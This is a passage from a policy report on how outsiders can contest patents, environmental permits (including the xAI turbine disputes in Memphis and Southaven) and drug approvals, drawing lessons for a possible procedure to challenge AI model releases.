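The rule was still not final in mid-October 2026, when supporters were pressing for it (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). In November, Squires returned the decisions on the merits to panels of judges (Quinn, 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*).

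Congress did not change the statute during this period, and the courts have mostly declined to intervene. In an earlier dispute over discretionary refusals, the Federal Circuit held that the USPTO's instructions were a statement of policy that did not require public comment, according to the National Law Review's *USPTO Director IPR Institution Discretion Survives APA Challenge* (2026). If a law on model releases gave an official the same discretion, that official could refuse most challenges without new legislation.

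### Opposition at the European Patent Office

The European Patent Office (EPO) also accepts challenges for nine months after the grant, but it requires much less of the objector. Under Article 99 of the European Patent Convention, any person can oppose a patent, even with no interest in the outcome. The EPO has no counterpart to the "more likely than not" test, and it fully examines any opposition that meets the formal requirements.

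The opponent can be a nominee, often called a straw man. A company that doesn't want the patent's owner to know it is worried can have a law firm file the opposition in the firm's own name. The EPO's highest appeal body accepted this in 1999, except where it abuses the process, for instance because the nominee is acting for the owner.

The American rule on naming the real party would matter less in Europe. A losing opponent there can still attack the patent in court, so the EPO has no estoppel to enforce and less need to know who is paying for the challenge. It can also continue a case after the opponent withdraws.

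Opponents contest roughly 2 to 3 percent of European patents, down from about 5 percent in the 2000s. That is still around a hundred times the rate of American post-grant review. Historically, the European Patent Office has revoked about a third of contested patents, narrowed about a third, and left about a third unchanged. The office aims to decide simple cases within 15 months of the end of the opposition window. An appeal can add years, and a revoked patent stays in force until the appeal ends.

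### India's opposition before the grant

Under section 25 of India's Patents Act, any person can oppose a patent application once the patent office has published it, and the office can't grant the patent for at least six months after publication. After the grant, only a "person interested" can oppose it, within one year. European trademark law, by contrast, allows the full public challenge only after registration.

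Patients have used the Indian procedure with some success. In 2019 two tuberculosis survivors, Nandita Venkatesan and Phumeza Tisile, opposed Johnson & Johnson's application for a salt form of the drug bedaquiline. The patent office rejected the application in March 2023. A patent would have extended the company's protection from 2023 to 2027. Neither woman was a competitor, so under a test like the one in *Curtin* they would probably have had no right to object.

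The opposition took four years, but the application had already been pending for about ten before the opposition was filed, so it is hard to attribute most of the wait to the opposition. Comparisons between opposed and unopposed applications may also overstate the delay that opposition causes, because people tend to oppose patents on valuable drugs, which may take longer to examine anyway.

This design makes delay easy, though. The six months are a minimum, and people can keep filing until the office grants the patent, so a new objection can arrive just as the office finishes with the last one. In *Dhaval Diyora v. Union of India* (2020), the Bombay High Court criticized late filings by people with no evident stake. In 2024 the government introduced a filing fee and told officials to check first whether an opposition deserved to proceed.

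Like a trademark applicant, an Indian patent applicant can sell its product while its application is pending. Once it has the patent, it can claim damages for copying that took place after the application was published.

### What a revocation rate measures

Challenged patents are not a random sample, because people pay to attack a patent when it stands in their way and they think they can win. The rough split into thirds in Europe therefore doesn't show that two out of three patents are defective.

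Suppose an office grants 100,000 patents, of which 10,000 are invalid. Challengers contest 1,500 of the invalid patents and 500 of the valid ones, and the tribunal decides every case correctly. It revokes 75 percent of the patents it reviews, although only 10 percent of all the granted patents are invalid, and it never reviews the other 8,500 invalid ones.

Settlements and screening then remove more cases before the final ruling. In the USPTO's figures for fiscal 2025, which combine post-grant and inter partes reviews, the result depends heavily on what one counts.

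| Counted group | Share the Board found invalid |
|---|---|
| All 22,524 challenged claims | 22% |
| The 10,767 claims in reviews that began | 47% |
| All 1,470 petitions that ended | 17% lost every claim under decision |
| The 387 petitions with a final decision | 65% lost every claim under decision, and another 19% lost some |

Supporters of the Board face the same difficulty. Public Citizen reports that challengers have won at least partly in 45 percent of the Board's completed proceedings, close to the 42 percent invalidity rate in court, and takes this as a sign that the Board is no harsher than the courts. But the Board and the courts hear different arguments, and challengers choose which cases to bring where, so the rates could be similar even if the standards were quite different.

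To estimate its error rate, a regulator of model releases would therefore have to re-examine some releases chosen at random. Upholding half of all objections would not show that half its approvals were wrong, and some approvals could be wrong even if nobody objected.

### Cancelling a patent and recalling a model

Because review happens after the grant, most applicants don't have to wait for it. In fiscal 2025 the Board closed challenges to 1,234 patents while the USPTO went on granting hundreds of thousands. Reviewing patents this late works because canceling a claim undoes most of the harm. The owner can no longer enforce it against anyone. But a company that paid for a license or abandoned a product because of a bad patent often gets nothing back.

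Challenges to a hosted model could likewise come after release, but the ruling would have to come within weeks, because after 18 months the developer may well have replaced the model. This would not work for open weights, because no ruling can recall the copies. Objections would have to come before release, as they come before a grant in India, but with a closing date, which the Indian procedure lacks.

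## What happens when outsiders contest an environmental permit?

Companies need an environmental permit before they build or run many kinds of factory and power plant. American environmental law lets the people who breathe the exhaust contest the permit at three levels, even though they usually have no commercial stake in it. While the permit is a draft, anyone can send comments, which the agency has to consider. After the agency decides, an objector can appeal to a board or a higher agency and get a ruling. As a last resort, the objector can sue, and a judge will mainly consider whether the agency followed the law, not whether the plant is a good idea.

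### Petitions against operating permits

The US Clean Air Act requires each large source of pollution to have an operating permit, which collects the air rules that apply to that source in one document. State and local agencies issue most of these permits under the supervision of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The state agency publishes a draft and takes comments for at least 30 days. It then sends the proposed permit to the EPA, which has 45 days to object if the permit violates the Act. If the EPA does not object, any person has another 60 days to petition it to do so, and the EPA must answer within 60 days of receiving the petition. Under these deadlines, an outsider should get a ruling within 165 days after the EPA receives the proposed permit.

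The petitioner doesn't have to live near the plant. The petition can rely only on objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period, though the Act makes exceptions for points that nobody could practicably have raised in time and for grounds that arose later. The requirement to raise objections early stops objectors from holding back their best argument until the state can no longer fix the draft. It is hard on people who hear of the plant late or can't find an engineer within 30 days. Security researchers who first got access to a frontier model at launch would need a similar exception.

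If the petitioner demonstrates that the permit violates the Act, the EPA has to object. The state then has 90 days to correct the permit before the EPA takes over the decision. Unlike the patent office's Director, the EPA can't turn down a sound petition for policy reasons.

The EPA often misses its 60-day deadline to answer a petition, and the petitioner can then sue for an answer. Meanwhile the plant can usually keep running, because a petition doesn't suspend a permit that the state has already issued.

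### Construction permits and the automatic stay

A company that wants to build a major new source of pollution also needs a construction permit. In areas that meet the national air standards, it must show that the plant won't push pollution above set limits and that it will use the best available controls.

When the EPA issues such a permit itself, anyone who commented on the draft or took part in the public hearing has 30 days to appeal to the Environmental Appeals Board, a panel of judges within the agency. The permit doesn't take effect until the appeal is over. Building without a permit is illegal, so even a weak appeal automatically stops construction.

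Appeals against Shell's Arctic drilling permits led to a fuller analysis and delayed the oil company by at least one short drilling season. In 2010, the EPA gave Shell air permits for a drillship off Alaska, and Alaska Native and environmental groups appealed. The EPA's Environmental Appeals Board sent the permits back that December, partly because the agency had not properly considered the effect of nitrogen dioxide on Native communities. Shell then called off its drilling for 2011. The EPA issued new permits in autumn 2011, the Board upheld them in early 2012, and Shell began drilling that September.

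An automatic stay is easier to justify for construction than for operation. An agency can order a running plant to add a filter, but once a company has spent a billion dollars on a building, few officials will make it tear the building down. Lawmakers could draw a similar line between open-weight and hosted releases.

Most states, including Mississippi, issue their own construction permits under plans the EPA has approved. Appeals of these permits go to state bodies, and state law determines whether an appeal delays the permit from taking effect.

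### Lawsuits over environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency has to write an environmental impact statement, which can run to thousands of pages. The agency can still approve a harmful project if it has described the damage properly.

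NEPA doesn't contain a right to sue. Opponents rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on challenging federal agencies, and argue that the agency's environmental study was missing or inadequate. They normally have six years to file, though Congress has set shorter deadlines for some projects, and they must meet the constitutional rules on standing. A judge who agrees with them usually sends the study back to the agency and may cancel the approval in the meantime. The project can continue during the lawsuit unless the opponents win an injunction.

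One such case concerned a product, alfalfa that the company Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. The Department of Agriculture lifted its restrictions on the crop in 2005. Conventional seed growers and environmental groups sued, fearing that pollen would carry the gene into other fields. In 2007 a judge ruled that the Department should have written an impact statement, canceled the 2005 decision and banned nearly all new planting. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), holding that judges can't presume that a NEPA violation justifies an injunction. The cancellation stood, so planting resumed only after the Department had finished the impact statement and approved the crop again in 2011.

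Farmers had been planting the alfalfa for almost two years by the time of the ban. If the gene had spread widely in that time, the court could not have reversed the spread.

### What *Seven County* changed

The Supreme Court made NEPA suits much harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a planned railway of about 88 miles to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved it in 2021 after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. An appeals court ruled for them in 2023, partly because the Board had not fully examined the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the pollution from refining the oil.

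All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail a study needs and which effects it covers. An agency doesn't have to study the effects of other projects, such as new oil wells or distant refineries, that are separate in time or place from the one it is deciding on. Even if a study has gaps, a court shouldn't automatically cancel the approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better study.

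Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, reached the same result on a narrower ground. She reasoned that the Board could ignore the drilling and refining because it had no legal power to reject the railway over what others did with the oil.

Either approach would be a serious obstacle if lawmakers copied it for AI, because much of the danger from a frontier model comes from what other people do with it after release. An agency that only had to examine the direct effects of putting a model on a server could leave out a cyberattack by a customer. A law on contesting releases would have to name misuse by others as a ground and give the agency power to act on it.

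### How much delay do the lawsuits cause?

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, studied 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), it found that agencies won about 80 percent of them. An average of 4.2 years passed between publication of the environmental review and the end of the appeal. Nonprofit groups brought 72 percent of the challenges, and ten organizations brought 35 percent.

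The Institute concludes that the suits mostly delay projects that courts go on to approve. The win rate partly supports that, but agencies still lost about one case in five, and the sample leaves out every suit that ended in a trial court, which are usually shorter. The 4.2 years also include the time before anyone sued, and some projects were going ahead during those years because a NEPA suit doesn't stop a project automatically. The figure measures how long the legal uncertainty lasted, which can be much longer than the delay to construction.

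Other researchers find that lawsuits are rare. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reviewed 1,499 federal court cases and estimated that opponents challenge about one in 450 NEPA decisions. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) later studied more than 41,000 US Forest Service decisions and traced much of the delay to other causes, including limited budgets, staff turnover and slow answers from applicants.

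The one-in-450 figure is a poor guide to large projects, though, because most NEPA decisions concern small, routine matters that few people would bother to fight. In *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), Bennon and Wilson studied 355 projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 percent of them in court, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

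Frontier releases would probably resemble Bennon and Wilson's sample more closely, since few happen each year and each attracts a lot of attention. Counting lawsuits also misses what agencies do to avoid them. An official who expects to be sued has good reason to add another year of study and another thousand pages, and court records don't show that delay.

The evidence on the benefits of public participation is more favorable but harder to apply. The National Research Council, in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), concluded that participation improves decisions and makes the public more likely to accept them when agencies do it well, but can make matters worse when they do it badly. Beierle (2002), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, examined 239 cases and found that most had produced better decisions than would have been likely otherwise,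 often because participants brought new information or ideas.

Most of this research covers workshops, advisory committees and negotiations, where people talk before the agency has made up its mind. It doesn't show that a formal objection at the end has the same effect. If anything, it supports giving outside testers a role well before the release date, with a formal objection as the fallback.

### The gas turbines that power xAI

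The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has been through all three levels since 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, depends on two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus and Colossus 2. To get electricity quickly, the company brought in dozens of gas turbines on trailers and began running them before it had air permits.

At the first site, local officials treated the trailers as temporary equipment that needed no permit for 364 days. xAI applied for a permit only for 15 permanent turbines. The Shelby County Health Department granted it on July 2, 2025, after receiving more than 1,000 public comments, as Hardiman (2025) reported in *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit*.

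Two weeks later the civil rights organization NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board. They argued that the exemption was meant for things like construction equipment and small generators, and that the Clean Air Act excludes turbines of this size from it. According to the NAACP (2025), the mistake also led the department to issue the wrong permit, because it treated the data center as a new, minor source of pollution when the site was already running and needed the stricter permit for a major modification.

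The Board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on December 15, after a seven-hour hearing. The Tri-State Defender reported that xAI had by then removed the temporary turbines, which counted in its favor. A lawyer for the company called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the health department said the EPA had told it the turbines needed no permit. One Board member said the decision had not been easy for a citizen board, according to the Memphis Flyer. The objectors' lawyer complained that the Board had never considered the merits.

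A month later the EPA issued a rule that undercut the department's position. The NAACP read the rule as confirming that companies had never been allowed to run large turbines without a permit, and its lawyers asked the Board to make the department change its policy. The objectors had made much the same legal argument in July, but the Board had deferred to the department's account of what the EPA had told it.

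For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt from permitting because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. Neighbors therefore lost the first two levels of challenge, since they had no draft permit to comment on and no permit decision to appeal. People who object to a model release in the United States are in much the same position today.

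xAI started with 18 temporary turbines there and had 57 by June 2026, DeSoto County News reported from court filings. The state regulator's emails put the number at 59, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Thermal images taken for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* showed 15 of them in operation after the EPA's January rule.

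The company did seek a permit for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. About 30 residents spoke against it at a hearing in February 2026, but the state's Permit Board approved it unanimously on March 10, as Rozier (2026) reported. The objectors had good reason to complain about the short notice. The regulator announced the March meeting five days ahead and sent its replies to public comments three days before the vote, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). The meeting also fell on an election day and was nearly three hours' drive from Southaven.

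On April 9 the NAACP appealed, along with Young, Gifted & Green and a residents' group, the Safe and Sound Coalition. According to the NAACP (2026), the regulator relied on xAI's own flawed model of how the pollution would spread and failed to require offsets (cuts by other polluters nearby), even though the area already violated the federal smog standard.

The appeal went back to the board that had granted the permit. The board heard two days of evidence in November and upheld its decision, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described the regulator as having "ruled in favor of itself". The board may have been right about the modeling, but people who lose twice before the same officials are unlikely to feel they had an independent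 hearing. A law on model releases could avoid this by having someone who took no part in the approval hear objections.

### The federal suit over the temporary turbines

The NAACP also sued in federal court over the temporary turbines on April 14, 2026. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter directly if they give notice first. The NAACP is asking the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, order the best available pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. According to the complaint, there were at least 27 turbines, which together could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

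In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to shut the turbines down before trial. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) quoted the NAACP's argument that there is "nothing 'mobile'" about machines that weigh 200,000 pounds and are more than 100 feet long. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) noted that the court had set a hearing for August 24, but the court then postponed it, according to the investment site Webull.

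The Justice Department backed xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the Constitution leaves the enforcement of federal law to the executive branch, so a private suit can't go on if the government objects. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, finding no plausible reading of the Act that would let the government end a citizen's suit on its own. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups that represent the NAACP, recounts the ruling in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

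Four days later the government tried again with a formal claim against the NAACP. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) summarizes the filing, in which the government says the military relies on Grok and turning off its power would threaten national security. The government could make the same argument, probably with more force, against an objection to a model the military was already using. If lawmakers wanted objections to survive such intervention, they would have to specify whether the government could end an objection and what evidence it would need.

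On October 30 Judge Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she concluded the turbines are not exempt from the permit rules as "mobile sources". The state regulator had told xAI that they were exempt, but its view did not bind the court.

The objectors have lost both permit appeals and won the main rulings so far in the lawsuit, but neither October ruling ordered xAI to turn anything off. The company has agreed with the state to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, Webull reports. If it keeps to that schedule and the court doesn't act sooner, the turbines will have run for nearly two years. Any penalties or useful precedent the NAACP might win would come after residents had breathed the exhaust.

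The objectors caused little delay here, since xAI kept its power supply throughout. The company can also fairly say that it asked the regulator first and relied on the answer. A developer that released a model after an official told it no review was needed would want some protection from penalties if a court later disagreed, but that protection need not include the right to keep the model online.

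### Challenging a product approval in the European Union

European environmental groups can contest the approval of a product because of its risks. The procedure comes from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. The EU applied the treaty to its own institutions in a 2006 regulation, which it broadened in 2021.

Genetically modified crops are the best-known example. A company that wants to sell one in the EU as food or animal feed applies for authorization, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks. The public has 30 days to comment on the assessment. The European Commission then consults the member states and makes a decision. An authorization lasts ten years.

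A group that disagrees with a Commission decision can ask the Commission to review it. The group has to be an independent nonprofit that has worked on environmental protection for more than two years. Since 2023, other members of the public have also been able to ask, for example when 4,000 people from at least five member states support the request. Applicants have eight weeks to file, and the Commission normally has 16 weeks to reply, with a maximum of 22. Anyone it turns down can go to the EU's General Court. The product can stay on the market throughout.

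In 2012 a German group, Testbiotech, and two other organizations asked the European Commission to review its approval of a Monsanto soybean. The Commission refused, the General Court upheld the refusal in 2016, and the Court of Justice did the same in 2019. Under the 2019 judgment, an objector must put forward facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise serious doubts about the Commission's assessment, but doesn't have to prove that the product is dangerous. It can't add new grounds once it gets to court.

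That test might work as a screening threshold for model releases, because outsiders rarely have the data to prove their case at the start. A reproducible jailbreak could raise serious doubts about a developer's safeguards even if nobody knew how much harm it would cause.

Testbiotech did better in 2018, in a dispute over soybeans with altered oils. The Commission had refused to examine some of the group's objections, saying that the health of people who ate the beans was not a matter of environmental law. The General Court disagreed and annulled the refusal. The Commission had to reconsider the request, but the authorizations remained in force.

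The first soybean case took seven years of the authorization's ten-year term, so even a win would have come with only about three years left.

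## Can outsiders contest a drug approval, and how has that power been used?

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Outsiders can speak at some public meetings, petition the FDA, ask it to suspend a decision, or sue after it has decided, but the law doesn't give them a general period for opposing an approval. Brand-name drug companies have used petitions heavily, often to keep cheaper copies of their own products off the market.

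### Why outsiders see so little of an application

Secrecy is the main obstacle to an opposition period. Under its rules, the FDA doesn't confirm that an application exists until it approves the drug, unless the company has already made the application public. Companies often announce their applications to investors, but the trial data and manufacturing details stay confidential, partly because they could save a competitor years of research. An outsider may therefore know that a decision is coming but be unable to check the evidence for it.

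The FDA publishes the dates when it approves generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name drugs, but not the dates when their makers applied. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,222 generics approved between 2006 and 2015 and could establish the quarter of filing for only 73 percent of them, often by estimating it from the application's serial number. In 2016 the FDA also began removing filing dates from its approval letters.

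The law does guarantee notice to one kind of outsider, the owner of a brand company's patent that a generic company disputes. Under GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, the generic company must tell the owner that it has applied to the FDA and explain why it thinks the patent is invalid or not infringed. The company with the most to lose from a generic is therefore often among the first to hear of it, while patients and doctors get no such notice.

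### From advisory committees to lawsuits

For some applications, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice at a public meeting. At least two business days beforehand, it normally publishes briefing papers that include a summary of the trial results. These papers are the best look at the evidence that most outsiders get before an approval. Anyone can ask to speak during the meeting's public comment period, which normally lasts at least an hour.

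The committee then usually votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result. In November 2020, one committee considered whether the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was adequate evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later. Speakers have even less power than the committee, since nobody has to answer the points they raise.

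A citizen petition entitles the sender to an answer. Any interested person can ask the FDA to take or refrain from an action, such as approving a drug, adding a warning or withdrawing a product. The petition must state the facts and legal arguments behind the request. The FDA puts it in a public file, where others can comment and the petitioner can add material. Staff from several scientific disciplines may have to review it. The FDA eventually grants or denies the request, in whole or in part, and explains why in a letter.

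The general rules give the FDA 180 days to respond to a petition, but it can meet that deadline by writing that it needs more time. Someone who wants to challenge an FDA decision in court normally has to petition the agency first, so a slow answer can delay the lawsuit.

An outsider can also petition the FDA to stay a decision. Unlike filing a trademark opposition, filing this petition doesn't automatically pause anything. The FDA is required to grant a stay only if the petitioner would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, has a serious case brought in good faith, and shows that public policy supports the delay and that the delay's benefits outweigh any harm to public health.

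After an approval, an opponent can sue the FDA under the Administrative Procedure Act, as opponents of building projects do. The drug normally stays on sale during the case. The opponent must have standing, and the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors to the rules on an abortion drug because they lacked it in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

### ViroPharma's campaign against generic Vancocin

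Generic companies don't have to repeat the original trials, but they do have to show that their product is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same active ingredient to the same part of the body at about the same rate and in the same amount. Brand companies' petitions often ask the FDA to require more bioequivalence tests.

In 2004, a small drug company called ViroPharma bought the rights to Vancocin capsules from Eli Lilly. The capsules treat a dangerous gut infection, and no patent protected them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, describes the case in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief*. By 2011, ViroPharma had nearly quadrupled the price of the smaller capsule, and yearly US sales had grown from about $40 million in 2003 to almost $300 million.

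Generic companies had stayed out of the market largely because the FDA recommended that they run expensive trials on sick patients. In February 2006 the FDA told one of them, Akorn, that it could instead use laboratory tests of how the capsules dissolved. ViroPharma petitioned against this the following month. According to the FTC, ViroPharma's own consultant, a former director of the FDA's bioequivalence division, had warned that it couldn't win without clinical data, but the company never supplied any. Lilly had won approval for the capsules in 1986 based on dissolution tests.

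By April 2012, ViroPharma had made at least 43 submissions to the FDA and filed three lawsuits. A panel of 16 independent experts unanimously rejected its claims in August 2009, but the submissions continued. The FDA approved generics from Akorn and two other companies on April 9, 2012, the same day it resolved the petition. The agency's reply ran to 87 pages, according to FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Takes Action for Alleged Anticompetitive Citizen Petitioning Activities* (2017). ViroPharma then argued in *ViroPharma Incorporated v. Hamburg* that it had a right to exclusive sales until December 2014 and that the FDA's rules required tests on people, but that suit also failed.

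The FTC sued in 2017, arguing that a generic would have won approval by 2010 without the petitioning, according to FDAnews' *Judge Partially Dismisses FTC Complaint Alleging Shire Used Fraudulent Petitions*. The drug company Shire (2017), which had bought ViroPharma in 2014, called the case "wholly without merit" and said it had played no part in the petitions.

No court decided whether the petitions were abusive. The FTC had sued under a law that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" competition rules, but ViroPharma had stopped years earlier, so the trial court dismissed the case and an appeals court agreed (Tyler 2020, *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*). The appeals judges also warned the FTC that suits over old petitions could discourage people from exercising their constitutional right to petition the government (quoted in CA3blog, *New opinion — FTC’s suit against drug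 maker was filed too late*). An American law that punished abusive objections to a model release would have to respect the same right.

It is hard to say how much time ViroPharma gained. Akorn waited five years for approval, but generic approvals were slow then anyway. The average wait in Feldman and colleagues' sample was just over four years, though every drug in it had also drawn a petition. The FTC's account of ViroPharma's motive is still persuasive, because the company kept making the same argument for more than two years after the expert panel had unanimously rejected it.

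### The 2007 reform

In 2007, Congress tried to stop this kind of delay by adding section 505(q) to the drug law. The section covers petitions asking the FDA to act on a pending application for a generic or modified version of an approved drug. In 2012, Congress extended it to biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made from living cells. It doesn't cover petitions against entirely new drugs.

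The FDA can no longer delay one of these approvals at an outsider's request unless the request is a formal written petition and the agency decides, after reading it, that a delay is "necessary to protect the public health". The agency must then notify the applicant within 30 days and summarize the issues. A similar rule for AI models would stop officials from delaying a release because of a private phone call like Amazon's. For open weights, though, lawmakers might prefer to make waiting the default.

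The FDA also has to give a final answer within 150 days, down from 180 days before 2012. It can't extend the deadline, even if the petitioner agrees or sends in more evidence.

Petitioners must certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have included the unfavorable information they know of. They must also state when they first learned the facts they rely on and name anyone who is paying them to file. The date can expose a company that held back a safety concern until its competitor was close to approval. Disclosing who is paying serves part of the same purpose as the patent office's rule on naming the real party in interest.

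The FDA can deny a petition immediately only if its main purpose is delay and it also raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. Requiring both makes the power hard to use against a company that can afford experts. Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, found that the FDA had never used it. In 2019 the FDA issued guidance saying that if it thought a petition was mainly meant to cause delay, it would refer the petition to the FTC and report it to Congress. It identified no such petitions in the year to September 2023, according to the FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*.

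The FDA says it has generally met the deadline, but partly by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. As a result, a brand company's complaint about a competitor can get an answer before a doctor's warning about a drug already on sale. A release authority could avoid this if it ranked objections by the danger they describe.

### Why most petitions fail but few officially cause delay

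Carrier and Minniti examined all 124 petitions that outsiders filed under section 505(q) from 2011 to 2015. Brand companies made up 108 of the 118 petitioners. The FDA reached 109 decisions on the substance, and Carrier and Minniti count 100 of them, or 92 percent, as denials.

The FDA's own figures show a lower denial rate. Of the 265 petitions it had resolved by September 2023, it denied 71 percent, granted 4 percent and gave mixed answers to 22 percent, while petitioners withdrew the rest. Most of the difference comes from the mixed answers. Carrier and Minniti read 23 of them and counted 17 as denials because the FDA had granted only something trivial. In one case, it rejected all of Abbott's substantive requests about testosterone gels but agreed to keep considering differences between their labels. Counting such answers as denials seems fair, though it depends on Carrier and Minniti's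 judgment of what is trivial.

Many petitions may have been denied for reasons other than bad faith. Petitioners usually can't see the generic company's application, so they can't point to a flaw in it. Feldman and colleagues found that most petitions asked the FDA to reject any generic that lacked certain tests, without identifying a particular application. The FDA often required those tests already. It was also ruling on objections to its own standards and may have been reluctant to admit a mistake.

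The timing is more suspicious. Feldman and colleagues identified 249 petitions that could have delayed a generic among all 1,790 citizen petitions filed at the FDA from 2000 to 2012. They could measure the time from petition to approval for 158 of the 249. Companies filed 33 of those 158, or 21 percent, in the last six months before the FDA approved the generic, more than in any other six-month period. Among petitions filed after the 2007 reform, 46 percent came in the last year before approval.

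Approval took about four years on average, so if petitions had been filed evenly over that time, only about one in eight would have come in the last six months. The researchers conclude that many petitions were last-ditch attempts to delay approval. That is plausible, but a few may have come late because the FDA had only just changed its testing advice. The sample also leaves out generics that the FDA never approved, so it would miss any petition that stopped a product for good.

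These findings seem to conflict with the FDA's official count of delays. In the year to September 2023, the agency approved 841 applications of the kinds section 505(q) covers and said petitions had delayed none of them. That was the latest year covered by the reports listed on the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* page in July 2026. For fiscal 2008 to 2015, the FDA reported that only six petitions had caused delays, holding up eight products for between 9 and 138 days.

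A high denial rate is compatible with a low count of delays. The denial rate measures how often the FDA rejected the petitioner's arguments. The official count of delays apparently includes only approvals that the FDA formally held back because of a petition, which Carrier and Minniti call a narrow definition of delay. If reviewers spend two months answering a petition and so finish the generic's application two months later, the FDA may deny the petition and record no delay.

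Carrier and Minniti found six generics that the FDA approved on the same day it denied a petition against them, and another 17 that it approved in the same month. They suspect the FDA was waiting to resolve the petition first. It may instead have settled a scientific question relevant to both decisions and then issued them together. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened because the review files are confidential.

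Even a small chance of delaying generics can make a petition worth filing, so a brand company could lose nearly every petition it filed and still come out ahead. A drug that sells $1 billion a year brings in about $250 million a quarter. A petition with a 2 percent chance of keeping generics away for one quarter would be worth up to $5 million to the company, probably well above the cost of writing it.

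The number of petitions has fallen sharply. The FDA resolved 28 under section 505(q) in fiscal 2017 but only three in 2023, and it received four that year. The agency thinks its 2019 guidance may have contributed to the decline by promising more scrutiny and changing how staff set priorities. The drop began in fiscal 2019, before the final guidance came out, but the FDA had published a draft at the start of that year. Companies may also have turned to other ways of delaying generics, so fewer petitions don't necessarily mean less delay.

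### Petitions that raised real safety problems

Some petitions have led the FDA to protect patients. In December 2009 Public Citizen asked it to ban the weight-loss drug sibutramine, citing reports of harm to patients and early results from a trial of the drug's effects on the heart. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in October 2010 at the FDA's request, and the FDA granted the petition in January 2011. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) lists it among 23 successful petitions by people and groups other than manufacturers. Other petitions on the list led to stronger warnings for opioids, thalidomide and a family of antibiotics that can rupture tendons.

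Companies that object can also be right. In 2011 two drug makers, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics, asked the FDA to limit certain impurities in oxycodone painkillers. The FDA had been trying since 2002 to reduce these impurities, which might damage DNA. It agreed to require limits or proof of safety within six months, but rejected some of the companies' other requests. A rule that barred competitors from objecting would have blocked this petition.

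But ordinary petitioners rarely succeeded. Chen and colleagues reviewed 346 petitions that individuals, nonprofits and other non-manufacturers filed from 2001 to 2013. By March 2016 the FDA had decided 204 of them and granted a substantive request in only 23. Decisions took 2.85 years on average, and another 127 were still pending. The FDA rejected these petitions almost as often as it rejected brand companies' petitions against generics, although these petitioners had much less to gain from delay. A high denial rate alone is therefore weak evidence of abuse.

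Petitions seem to have done better when they included good data. The attorneys general of Connecticut and Illinois each won a warning with a petition that included data from outside researchers or from Public Citizen. The FDA had denied four of their earlier petitions, which had no such data. These cases are few, but they fit the wider pattern. Chen and colleagues found that two-thirds of denials rested on scientific or factual grounds, often because the petitioner hadn't supplied enough evidence.

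### Outside submissions in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new drugs for the European Union, has no opposition period either. It publishes a list of the medicines it is evaluating, and outsiders can write to the agency, but they don't become parties to the case or see the full application.

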